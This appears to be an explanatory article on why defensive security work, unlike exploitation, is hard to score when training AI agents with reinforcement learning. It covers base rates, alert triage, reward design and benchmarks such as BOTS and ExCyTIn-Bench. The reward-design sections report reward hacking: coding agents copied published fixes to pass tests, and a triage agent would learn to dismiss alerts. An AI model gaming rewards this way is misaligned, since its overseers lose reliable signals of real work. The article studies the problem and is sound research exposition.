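# Scarce ground truth for rewarding intrusion detection and threat hunting

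## What intrusion detection, threat hunting and rewards are

Intrusion detection means watching a computer system or network for signs that someone has broken in or is misusing it. Threat hunting means searching for intruders that automatic alarms may have missed. AI developers now train language models for security work with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This requires a trustworthy score. Attacks can usually be scored reliably because a break-in either works or fails. Defense has to be scored against ground truth, meaning what actually happened on a system rather than what a detector or analyst concluded, and people seldom know more than part of that on a working network.

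### An intrusion and the records it leaves

Calder Freight is an invented company with 800 employees and about 1,000 computers. It keeps telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers and networks record about their own activity. Its endpoint logs, recorded on laptops and servers, list which programs ran, who started them and which files they opened. Its login logs list every attempt to sign in, with the account, time, origin and result. Its network logs list connections between machines, with their times and sizes but usually not their content.

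A clerk in the accounts department gets an email that seems to come from the IT team. She follows the link and types her password into a copy of Calder's login page. The sender uses the password for the next two and a half weeks.

| Day | What the intruder does | Record at Calder | Harmless event with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects the clerk's password on a fake page | Network log: her workstation visited an unfamiliar web address | Anyone following a new link |
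| 3 | Signs in to the remote-access service as the clerk at 02:14 | Login log: correct password, from an address at a foreign hosting company | An employee traveling, or using a privacy service |
| 3 | Lists Calder's users and machines from the clerk's workstation | Endpoint log: a command window under her name, with each command | IT support tracing a fault |
| 9 | Finds the backup account's password in an old script on the shared file server | Endpoint log: her account opened a file in a folder it rarely uses | The clerk looking for a template |
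| 10 | Signs in to the backup server with that account | Login log: correct password, from the clerk's workstation | An administrator testing a backup from the nearest desk |
| 17 | Packs the customer contracts on the contracts server and uploads them | Endpoint log: an archiving program ran. Network log: 40 GB went to a cloud storage service in four hours | The IT team moving old files to the cloud |

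The intruder used no malicious software, exploited no programming error and entered only correct passwords. The endpoint logs carry the most detail. On day 17, the network log gives a size and a destination, while the endpoint log gives the folder that went into the archive. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research company, rates endpoint data as more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming an intrusion. A reader of the table knows the second column only because the story is invented. Calder's staff have only the third column, scattered among millions of other lines.

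### Alerts, triage and hunts

Calder's security operations center (SOC) consists of five people who watch telemetry, sort alerts and investigate incidents. MITRE observes that most organizations generate more data than such a team can process, so software reads the records first. When records meet a condition, the software sends an alert, a notice that an event may deserve a person's attention. The alert usually contains only basic facts, so the analyst has to open the logs for the rest.

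There are two common ways to write the condition, and the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both. (NIST retired a draft revision in 2022 without replacing it. The guide's descriptions of products have aged more than its definitions.) Signature detection compares events with patterns from known attacks. One example in the guide matches an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", so an attacker can evade the signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures work very well on known threats and poorly on new or disguised ones. At Calder, a signature for a well-known password-stealing tool would have matched nothing, because the intruder never ran such a tool.

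Anomaly detection software builds a profile of normal activity over a training period of days or weeks, then alerts on large deviations from it. If web traffic normally takes 13% of a network's bandwidth on a workday, a much larger share triggers an alert. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags rare, harmless activity. The NIST guide gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month and so never occurred during the training period. Analysts often have trouble working out why an anomaly alert fired and whether it was right. Adjusting either kind of detector to miss fewer attacks usually produces more false alarms.

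Triage is the quick first decision to dismiss an alert or pass it on. On day 17, Calder's anomaly detector sends an alert because the contracts server has sent out more than 2 GB in a night for the first time. An analyst opens it the next morning, recognizes the destination as the storage service where the IT team has been moving old files all month, and closes the alert as "harmless." That verdict is a label, which marks a record, a host or an incident as malicious or harmless. In this case the label is wrong, though the analyst's reasoning was understandable.

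*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which twelve employees of one SOC triaged real alarms from their own center and explained their decisions. They decided correctly in 83% of cases. The sample is small, and "correct" means agreement with a reference verdict, which someone also had to reach and may have gotten wrong. Still, an error in about one decision out of six is a warning against treating closed alerts as ground truth.

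An alert that survives triage leads to an investigation. Analysts collect the surrounding records and try to reconstruct which account and machines were involved, when the intruder first got in, and what left the network. This produces far better labels than triage because it can mark every step in the table, not just the one that raised the alarm. Calder does not investigate in March because its only relevant alert is closed.

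A threat hunt starts from a hypothesis and needs no alert. NIST's threat hunting control, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RA 10* page, defines the objective as tracking and disrupting adversaries as early in the attack as possible, and contrasts hunting with passive protections such as firewalls. *What Is Threat Hunting?*, from the log-analysis vendor Splunk, separates hunts that test a specific hunch from baseline hunts, in which the hunter first establishes what is normal and then searches for deviations. Even a baseline hunt rests on the loose hypothesis that an intruder's activity would stand out.

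On day 61 a Calder analyst tests a specific hypothesis, that an intruder is using an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. She lists every login by such accounts over the past 90 days from a machine the account had not used before. She finds fourteen, and administrators can explain thirteen. The other is the backup account logging in from a clerk's workstation on day 10. From that login she traces the intrusion back to day 3 and forward to the contracts. The intruder's dwell time, from entry to discovery, was 58 days. Had she searched only the past 30 days, she would have reported nothing. A hunt that reports no intrusion, whether or not one was present, is an empty hunt.

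Hunting takes senior people away from other work. Jack Naglieri, chief executive of the security vendor Panther Security, wrote in a commentary for SC Media that most organizations run formal hunts a few times a year, if at all. He expects AI agents to change this by forming and testing hypotheses on a rolling basis, though he says most teams so far use agents for the narrower job of triaging alerts. He has a commercial interest in this prediction and offers no measurements to support it. The prediction does explain why people want to train such agents, which requires some way to tell a good hunt from a bad one.

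### Four outcomes and three measures

Suppose a detector gives one verdict on each of Calder's 1,000 computers for March. The intruder worked on four of them: the clerk's workstation, the shared file server, the backup server and the contracts server. The detector raises an alarm on twelve computers, including three of those four.

| | Intruder was there | Intruder was not there |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True positive: 3 | False positive: 9 |
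| No alarm | False negative: 1 | True negative: 987 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, 9 / (9 + 987), or about 0.9%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because clean computers vastly outnumber compromised ones.

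The columns of the table require ground truth, but the rows need only the detector's output, so Calder can always count its twelve alarms. In April, going by its own labels, the SOC would have put all twelve in the false positive cell and nothing in the left-hand column. Precision would have been zero, and recall would have been undefined because there would have been no known attacks to divide by.

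These measures leave things out even when the labels are right. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, point out that the usual accuracy figures give no credit for early detection, for protecting the most valuable data or for saving the operators' time. An alarm on day 3 counts the same as one on day 17. DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran one of the earliest systematic evaluations in 1998 and reported false alarms per day instead of a rate, to reflect the analysts' workload. The false positive rate also depends on where the detector runs. A NIST bulletin (2003) defines it for a given environment over a particular time frame, so Calder cannot simply adopt a figure from a hospital or a bank.

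### Labels, rewards and tests

People who build detectors use ground truth, or a substitute for it, to label training data, assign rewards, and test the finished system.

Training on labels is the oldest of the three. The developer shows a model many labeled records and adjusts it until its verdicts match the labels. Random mistakes in the labels mostly blur what the model learns, and more data can partly make up for them. Mistakes with a pattern do more damage because the model learns the pattern. If Calder's analysts close every large upload to the storage service as harmless, a model trained on their decisions will do the same. An anomaly detector needs no labels on single records, but its training treats everything recorded during the training period as normal. The NIST guide describes the accidental inclusion of malicious activity in the profile as a common problem, and notes that an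 attacker can cause it deliberately by starting with a small amount of malicious activity and increasing it slowly.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns from this score, called the reward, rather than by copying a correct verdict. In capture-the-flag contests, for example, the organizers hide a secret string, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable machine, where only someone who breaks in can read it. A program compares the submitted string with the real one and returns 1 or 0. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to language-model agents on such challenges. In one common version of the algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and training compares them.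 If 4 of 16 attempts capture the flag, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. Training pushes the model toward the successful attempts in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why Xiaomi's LLM-Core team filters out such groups in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

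Other security tasks have checks nearly as clean. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains agents to gain root, meaning full administrative control, on Linux machines, and verifies root directly. The reward also includes adjustments for cost and malformed tool calls, but they are small enough that every success earns more than every failure. The designers considered rewarding partial progress too but had no reliable way to verify it. *Minerva* (2026) uses the same method for defense, training models on cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, with a program that scores each answer against a known correct one. A defender's task can be checked this way when somebody already knows the answer, but nobody knew it for Calder's logs in March.

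An error in a reward differs from an error in a label because the model searches for whatever earns reward. *MiMo-V2.6* describes its own cybersecurity training, in which an agent must write an input that triggers one particular bug in a program. It states that the check must be accurate, deterministic and light on compute because it doubles as the reward. Large programs can crash in dozens of other ways, so a check that accepted any crash would reward the wrong ones. A check that rejected correct answers would discourage the right behavior. The team writes that either error corrupts the training.

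Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the designer did not intend. In coding tasks, some of Xiaomi's agents downloaded a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the published fix, which passed the tests. One such mistake would hardly matter in a set of a million labels, but in a reward it can spread, because training makes the shortcut more common each time it earns a high score. If an agent at Calder were rewarded whenever it agreed with the analysts' closing verdicts, it would earn full marks on the day 17 alert by dismissing it, and it would have an incentive to look for whatever features predict a dismissal.

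Errors in a test mislead the people choosing a detector but don't change the detector. Iannacone and Bridges recount that researchers found artifacts of the simulated network in the 1998 DARPA data that could bias any detection score computed on it. Wrong labels can also bias a test on real logs. If Calder had compared two products in April on its own March data, an alarm on the contracts server would have counted as a false positive, and the product that missed the theft would have scored higher than the one that caught it.

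## Why an all-clear cannot be scored the way an exploit can

Reinforcement learning needs an accurate check that takes little effort, and some tasks allow one far more readily than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a rule of thumb that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, but finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years. Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions by how good they are.

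Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so hard-to-check tasks rarely made the list. The mechanism is easier to defend. Training makes many small adjustments to a model, and each one helps only if the score behind it carries information.

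Applying the argument to security requires three further premises: running an exploit shows whether it works, an alarm gets checked because someone investigates it, and an all-clear (a verdict that there is no attack) gets checked only if something later contradicts it.

### What comes back after each verdict

*CyberGym*, a test for attacking agents, sets the kind of task that Xiaomi trained on, and it shows how an exploit checks itself. The agent receives a description of a real past vulnerability, along with the program's code from before the repair, and has to trigger the bug. *CyberGym* (2025) gives as one reason for choosing this task that running the program reliably settles whether the agent succeeded. *CyberFactory* (2026) writes the check as a formula. Let b⁻ be the program before the repair, b⁺ the program after it, and x the agent's input:

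V(x) = 1 if b⁻ crashes on x and b⁺ does not; otherwise V(x) = 0.

The condition on b⁺ excludes crashes from unrelated bugs. An agent can run this check on every candidate without human help. The check can still go wrong, but engineers can inspect a faulty program and repair it. Xiaomi's team had to correct flawed *CyberGym* environments before using them to test *MiMo-V2.6*.

An alarm names a machine, an account and a time, which prompts an analyst to check it, though analysts cost money and make mistakes. An all-clear gives nobody a reason to look. Hamidreza Saghir writes in *The verification asymmetry* that when an agent closes an alert during training, a correct dismissal and a missed attack look identical at the moment the reward is due, and the missed attack may come to light months later.

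Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at Calder's day 17 alert, closing it in 12 and escalating it in 4. The only verdict available the next morning is the analyst's "harmless," so each dismissal earns 1 and each escalation earns 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 leaves +0.25 for each dismissal and −0.75 for each escalation, so training pushes the agent toward dismissal. Given what Calder learned on day 61, escalating was correct, and the same calculation would give each escalation +0.75 and each dismissal −0.25. Delaying all rewards until the truth is known would not help much, because nobody reopens most closed alerts.

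Sergej Epp's *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, an article that grew out of a security conference talk, reaches a similar view from practice. Attackers can get a yes-or-no answer on whether an exploit worked, whether the data got out, or whether they now have root access. Defenders have to build such checks themselves. Epp supports this with two projects. Google's Sec-Gemini, which uses language models to reconstruct timelines from logs, reached about 12% precision. Microsoft's Project Ire, which gave a model a sandbox, reverse-engineering tools, and a validator that compares the model's claims with expert-defined statements, reached 98% precision and 83% recall in classifying Windows drivers.

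Epp attributes the gap to the checks, but the tasks differ too. A driver is a single file that a tool can take apart repeatedly, while a timeline consists of traces of events that nobody can run again. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better checks from the effect of an object that is easier to analyze.

### "Does one exist?" and "are there none?"

Saghir also offers a logical explanation. He argues that one working exploit proves a vulnerability exists, but no finite number of examples can prove that a defender has caught every threat. The argument draws on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

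The distinction is sound, but it separates positive findings from negative ones, not offense from defense. An attacker who reports that a system has no way in is also making a universal claim, and a defender who reports that an intruder is using the backup account is making an existential one, which Calder's analyst supported with a single login. Offensive training looks easy to score because it rewards only positive findings, usually on targets where the designers already know there is something to find. An agent that gives up on a vulnerable machine scores zero. A SOC agent can't be trained on positive findings alone, because most of the alerts it will see are harmless and the right answer to them is negative.

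"Are there none?" also covers two different questions. One is whether Calder's detector would catch every attack anyone might devise, which no log can answer because some of those attacks haven't been invented yet. The other is whether an intruder was on Calder's network in March. That question covers 1,000 computers and 31 days, and its answer was already "yes" when the analyst closed the alert. Saghir's own example, an agent triaging an alert, is a bounded question of this second kind. The obstacle to rewarding that agent is that nobody knows the answer, not that the possible attacks are infinite.

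Reading every log would not necessarily show whether an all-clear is correct. Saghir points out that logs leave things out and that intruders suppress or forge entries, and much of what remains at Calder fits a harmless explanation as well as it fits an intrusion.

A missing answer is easier to deal with than an unanswerable question, because someone can sometimes arrange to know the answer beforehand. Wei illustrates the general method with a competition math problem, which becomes trivial to check once the checker has the answer key. In security, the designer can either ask about something people have already settled or stage the attack. Saghir considers letting an attacking agent supply the ground truth for a defending one, though the defender would then learn only the attacks its opponent can carry out. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) takes its ground-truth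 score from the simulator's count of compromises, which no production network can supply.

### Defensive work that comes with an answer key

Defenders do plenty of work that a program can check, which is an obvious objection to the whole argument. In threat intelligence, for example, analysts spend much of their time translating prose into standard codes. One vulnerability report describes a program that can write outside its allotted memory because a check is missing. The correct outputs are CWE-787, the number for that kind of flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a severity score of 7.8 out of 10.

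*Minerva* builds 16 kinds of training task from such catalogues, with 32,000 examples in total. The model might have to identify which MITRE ATT&CK technique a detection rule covers, or which countermeasures fit a described attack. The scoring program puts each answer into standard form, and a single identifier then has to match exactly. A model can earn partial reward for an answer close to the correct one in ATT&CK's hierarchy of techniques and sub-techniques. The reward for a list of countermeasures depends on its overlap with the correct list, and the reward for a severity score depends on its distance from the recorded score.

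Even a perfect answer key doesn't guarantee that a model learns. The weakness catalogue holds 944 identifiers, and *Minerva* gives the model eight attempts per question. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being fully correct, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and eight zeros give the model nothing to learn from. For questions without a fully correct attempt, *Minerva* shows the model the right answer, asks for a short justification, and discards justifications that fail its checks. It then trains the model on the original question and a justification that passed.

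Across four small open models and 12 tests, this raised the average score by 15.8 points over the untrained models and by 4.3 over plain reinforcement learning. The second gain was uneven, at only 0.4 points for one model. The clearest gains came on structured tasks close to those in training. None of the 16 training tasks requires the model to determine from a log whether anyone broke in.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an investigation. It uses logs from eight staged attacks, each modeled on a real one, against a fictional company that runs on Microsoft's cloud. The agent can search 57 tables of these logs. Microsoft's security products raised alerts during the attacks, and each alert lists the entities involved, such as accounts, machines or addresses.

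Wu and colleagues turn each incident into a graph that connects every alert to its entities. To make a question, a program picks two alerts. The first alert and two of its entities supply the background, and an entity attached to the second is the answer. A language model then words the question. Because the answer is an entity already in the graph, it is known before the question is written. The shortest path between the two alerts gives a reference solution, though an agent may take another route. In one case the reference solution needed two lookups, while the agent took a longer route through the email logs and still found the right account identifier.

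The path also allows partial credit. A correct final answer scores 1. Otherwise, the program checks the submitted answer for intermediate steps, giving 0.4 for the step just before the end, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on, multiplying by 0.4 each time. An agent that finds the last two intermediate steps but not the answer scores 0.56. The total stays below 0.67 however long the path is, so partial progress always scores less than a correct answer.

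The procedure yields 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that GPT-5 led with an average reward of 56.2%. The best result in the later paper is 0.606, from Claude Opus 4.5.

The answer key is limited to what the detectors caught. Every attack step in the staged incidents left an alert or incident record, which a real intruder would try hard to avoid. Wu and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o depended on these records as the agent. Its reward was 0.260 with raw logs and alerts, 0.213 with the alerts removed, and 0.459 with the alerts alone. Removing the alerts imitates an attack that evades the detectors, but the questions still come from alerts, so they can't cover a step that no detector noticed. The questions also tend to mention when events happened, which leaves the agent less to search for.

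Other defensive tasks can be checked in other ways. Microsoft has since released CTI-REALM, a benchmark for detection engineering, the work of writing and testing detection rules. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which agents attack and defend identical targets under the same conditions. When a defense counted only if the service stayed available, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant. This is evidence against any claim that AI must always be worse at defense, though it doesn't show that the two sides are equal.

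*I2C-GRPO* (2026) trains models to triage denial-of-service alerts. It reports that researchers generally do not use reinforcement learning on findings grounded in network records, even where a benchmark scores the intermediate steps.

### Cybench against Boss of the SOC

If having an answer key matters more than whether a task is offensive or defensive, models should do well on defensive questions that have one. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the same agent design on both kinds of task. For offense, they used Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. The defensive test was the first edition of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public contest in which players use Splunk's log-search software to investigate two attacks on a fictional company. It has 31 scored questions worth a total of 10,300 points.

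Agents on Cybench could run commands and programs. Agents on BOTS could also search the logs and make a limited number of outside lookups. A wrong BOTS answer revealed a hint that reduced the points still available. For 23 of the questions, the agent received the preceding questions and answers, which makes the task closer to continuing an investigation than to starting one. Each model went through both sets three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt.

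| Model | Cybench, challenges solved | BOTS, share of points | BOTS, question only, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% (refused 39 of 117 attempts) | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% (refused all 117 attempts) | 88.4% | 14.6% |

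The scores don't show that models are generally weak at defense. Several models did better on BOTS than on Cybench, partly because safety rules made some of them refuse offensive work. The two benchmarks' percentages also measure different things, so a gap between them is hard to interpret.

Kassianik and colleagues put more weight on how much a larger budget improves scores. They replayed finished runs and counted any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Without that limit, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on Cybench but 2.6 on BOTS, and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on Cybench but none on BOTS. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on BOTS but only 2.6 on Cybench, where it had already solved most of the challenges cheaply. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's BOTS cap to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a change with an uncertainty interval from −4.9 to +6.9 points. Some of those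 runs also hit a limit on the number of messages, which may have hidden a gain. The evidence for a weak budget effect therefore covers only a few models and two incidents.

Their explanation is that extra money on Cybench buys more attempts and more recoveries from false starts, while on BOTS it often buys more searches after the agent has already missed the important field. It may also matter that an agent can usually recognize a captured flag by its format, whereas a wrong account name looks just like a right one. The experiment doesn't test this.

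The last column of the table is a control for memorization. Splunk published the contest in 2017, so its questions and answers may be in training data. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the bare question, with no logs or tools, and three models still earned at least half the points. With the earlier questions and answers added, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.2%. If the questions were guessable, all the models should have scored about the same, but Fable 5 scored only 14.6%. The pattern is consistent with contamination, though we can't tell from it how the answers got in. This makes it hard to attribute GPT-5.5's 81.0% to investigative skill. Fable 5's 88.4% is better evidence of skill because the model could answer little without the logs.

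### Where the key runs out

Epp's list of checks that defenders can build includes replaying recorded attacks to see whether a detection rule fires, and writing a policy such as "this storage must not be public" as a test that a program can run. Both test something narrower than whether anyone has broken in. In a single incident at Calder, checks like these can settle some questions but not others.

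| Question at Calder | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which catalogue number fits this vulnerability report? | A public catalogue |
| Is the contracts folder open to the public? | The folder's settings |
| Does the new rule fire on a recorded password theft? | The recording |
| Which account did the intruder use on the backup server? | The investigation after day 61 |
| Was the day 17 upload harmless? | Nobody knew until day 61 |
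| Did the intruder also reach a fifth computer? | Nobody knows |
| Was anyone else on the network in March? | Nobody knows |

A program can score the first four, and it could score the fifth from day 61 onward. The last two are open searches, which are the threat hunter's job. Benchmarks for open hunting exist, but they have to use planted attacks. Every scored BOTS question and every question in *ExCyTIn-Bench* concerns an attack that the organizers staged. An agent trained only on such questions would never see a case where the right answer is that nothing happened.

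## Rare attacks and plentiful harmless anomalies

Almost every record on a working network is harmless. The base rate is the share of records, hosts or periods that are malicious. When it is tiny, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with the example of a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

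The same calculation works for a log. Let I mean that a record belongs to an intrusion, and A that the detector raises an alarm on it. Bayes' rule says:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is recall and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate. The result, P(I | A), is precision.

Axelsson assumed a small site that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each touching 10 records. The base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, about 66% of alarms are real if recall is perfect, and 58% if recall is a more realistic 70%. If the false positive rate rises to 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall. He concluded that a useful detector has to stay below one false alarm per 100,000 events.

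That limit depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate, and Axelsson had to guess that number. He knew of no experiments on this with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations and paper mills. Most of those operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

If a network has 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises about 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.001% and recall stays the same, the detector raises only about 10 false alarms a day, and about half of its alarms are real.

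An alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by recall divided by the false positive rate. For the first detector that factor is 99, which raises starting odds of 1 to 99,999 to only about 1 to 1,010. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would hardly change the result, while cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 1,000 would improve the odds by the same factor. Progress in reducing false positives has been slow. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most research detectors that do not rely on signatures still had false positive rates around one in 100, with a rare exception near one in 1,000.

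Unlike alarms, all-clears are nearly always correct. Someone who called every event on this network harmless, without looking, would be right 99.999% of the time. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. A correct all-clear is therefore very weak evidence that the detector works.

### Why a learner goes silent

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. On the network above, the policy of never raising an alarm is 99.999% accurate, while the first detector is 99.0% accurate. The second detector is also slightly less accurate than this policy. It makes about 10.1 mistakes a day (10 false alarms and 0.1 missed attacks), while the policy makes 10. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure because it gives a correctly ignored record the same weight as a caught attack.

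Giving a reward of 1 for every correct verdict is the same as rewarding accuracy, and the way reinforcement learning explores makes it even harder to learn to detect rare attacks. If each training task is one event drawn at random at the real base rate, the chance of seeing even one malicious event in 10,000 tasks is about 10%. On the harmless tasks, attempts that raise an alarm score below those that don't, so training makes alarms rarer. By the time an attack appears, the model may raise an alarm only once in 100 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has an 85% chance of containing no alarm, in which case all 16 get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

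The obvious fix is to penalize a missed attack more than a false alarm. If a false alarm carries a penalty of F, a miss carries a penalty of M, and correct verdicts carry none, raising an alarm gives a lower expected penalty whenever the probability of an attack is above F / (F + M). With equal penalties, the agent should raise an alarm only when an attack is more likely than not. The table gives each policy's total penalty for one day on the example network, counting a false alarm as 1.

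| Cost of a miss | Never alarm | 1% false positive rate | 0.001% false positive rate | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10.1 | 999,990 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 20 | 999,990 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 | 1,010 | 999,990 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,000,010 | 999,990 |

If training can produce the better detector, it will score best across a wide range of ratios between the penalty for a miss and the penalty for a false alarm. If the weaker detector is the best the model can reach, no ratio makes it useful. Never raising an alarm scores best until a miss is penalized about 1,010 times as heavily as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the best-scoring policy sends analysts 10,000 false alarms a day, and at ten million to one it raises an alarm on everything.

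In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint based mostly on simulation, Canale (2026) used a much milder reward to train a small open model to triage alerts in a simulated company of 200 people. The model received 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to a human for review. For a real attack, it received −1 for closing the alert and 0.5 for sending it for review. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing an alert and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, including when an alert has a one-in-three chance of being an attack.

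Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts showing attack types that were absent from its training. That figure rose to between 43% and 86% in all six reinforcement learning runs that started from this model. But in a separate run where the model had seen every attack type in training, wrongful closures fell from 27% to 16%.

Raising the penalty for a wrongful closure fivefold should have moved the threshold from 0.4 down to about 0.15. The results were mixed, with 43% and 70% wrongly closed under the heavier penalty, against 57% and 68% without it. Canale attributes this partly to how the algorithm scales rewards, which is to subtract the group's average and then divide by the group's spread. If 12 of 16 attempts close an attack alert and 4 send it for review, the closures end up at −0.58 and the reviews at +1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because the spread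 grows along with the penalty. Among alerts that the model can't tell apart, the pushes toward closing and toward reviewing then balance when half of them are attacks, whatever the penalty. A designer may have to change the share of attacks in the training tasks instead, which exposes the model to a base rate that no real network has. Canale could not test the explanation directly, and only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run gave the model anything to learn from.

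*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for incident-response agents, combines the share of attacks detected with the share of false alarms dismissed, and treats detection as three times as important. An agent that closes every alert or escalates every alert scores zero, because a zero on either part makes the whole score zero. The score doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. *SIR-Bench* estimates that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, for a combined score of about 0.86. If one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, an analyst in the middle of those ranges would escalate about 2,900 false alarms for every attack they escalated.

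### Unusual is not malicious

The arithmetic so far treats a detector as an imperfect measure of whether something is malicious, but an anomaly detector measures whether it is unusual. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding an anomaly and knowing what it means to the people running the network. A detector could identify unusual events perfectly and still raise only false alarms. A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help, because it keeps the most unusual events, which may not be the dangerous ones.

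New things happen constantly on real networks. Canale ran the same detectors on 58 days of authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recorded while a red team (people authorized to attack the network) was active. Signals for first-time events fired 32,000 times a day because people kept logging in to machines they had never used before. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detectors found red-team activity only once.

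Three cases show why the logs alone often can't distinguish an attack from a harmless anomaly. For the first, suppose one of Calder's administrators writes a script that logs in to every computer overnight from one account, runs a few commands and copies the results to a shared folder. An intruder mapping the network with an administrator's stolen password would leave the same records. A colleague who remembers the script can explain them in a minute, but that knowledge isn't in the telemetry.

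The second is a backup, which copies a company's most valuable data to another place in bulk, as a thief would. In Canale's simulation, thefts that appeared in only one system's log escaped every method that kept false alarms within the analysts' budget. Canale then added a separate baseline for each account, each database table and each hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour raised alarms on the nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts disguised as copying between data centers. Canale designed this fix after seeing the failures, so it may do less well on new thefts. The intruder at Calder also had the backup account's password and could have copied the contracts during the backup.

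The third case is an attacker who uses only tools that come with the operating system, known as living off the land. For example, the Windows program certutil manages digital certificates but can also download files, and blocking it would break legitimate work. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained models on commands for 16 such programs. The models averaged 99.4% accuracy in testing. In a virtual machine they flagged all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from the training data, while Windows Defender flagged 8. When Stamp ran them on live commands from clients' computers, they produced far more false alarms than he expected. He attributes this to the low base rate of malicious commands and recommends that such a model not send alerts on its own.

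AI agents now add to the harmless anomalies. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes coding agents that open command windows, read stored passwords, download packages and set up network tunnels as part of ordinary work. A detection system can't distinguish this activity from the early stages of an intrusion.

### What real alert streams contain

The best public count comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million network alerts that the center's SOC received between 2018 and 2022, and matched them to the reports the SOC wrote after successful attacks. They also worked out why the alerts had fired in the later part of the period, which covered 578 days with about 25,000 alerts a day.

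| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct alert with a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

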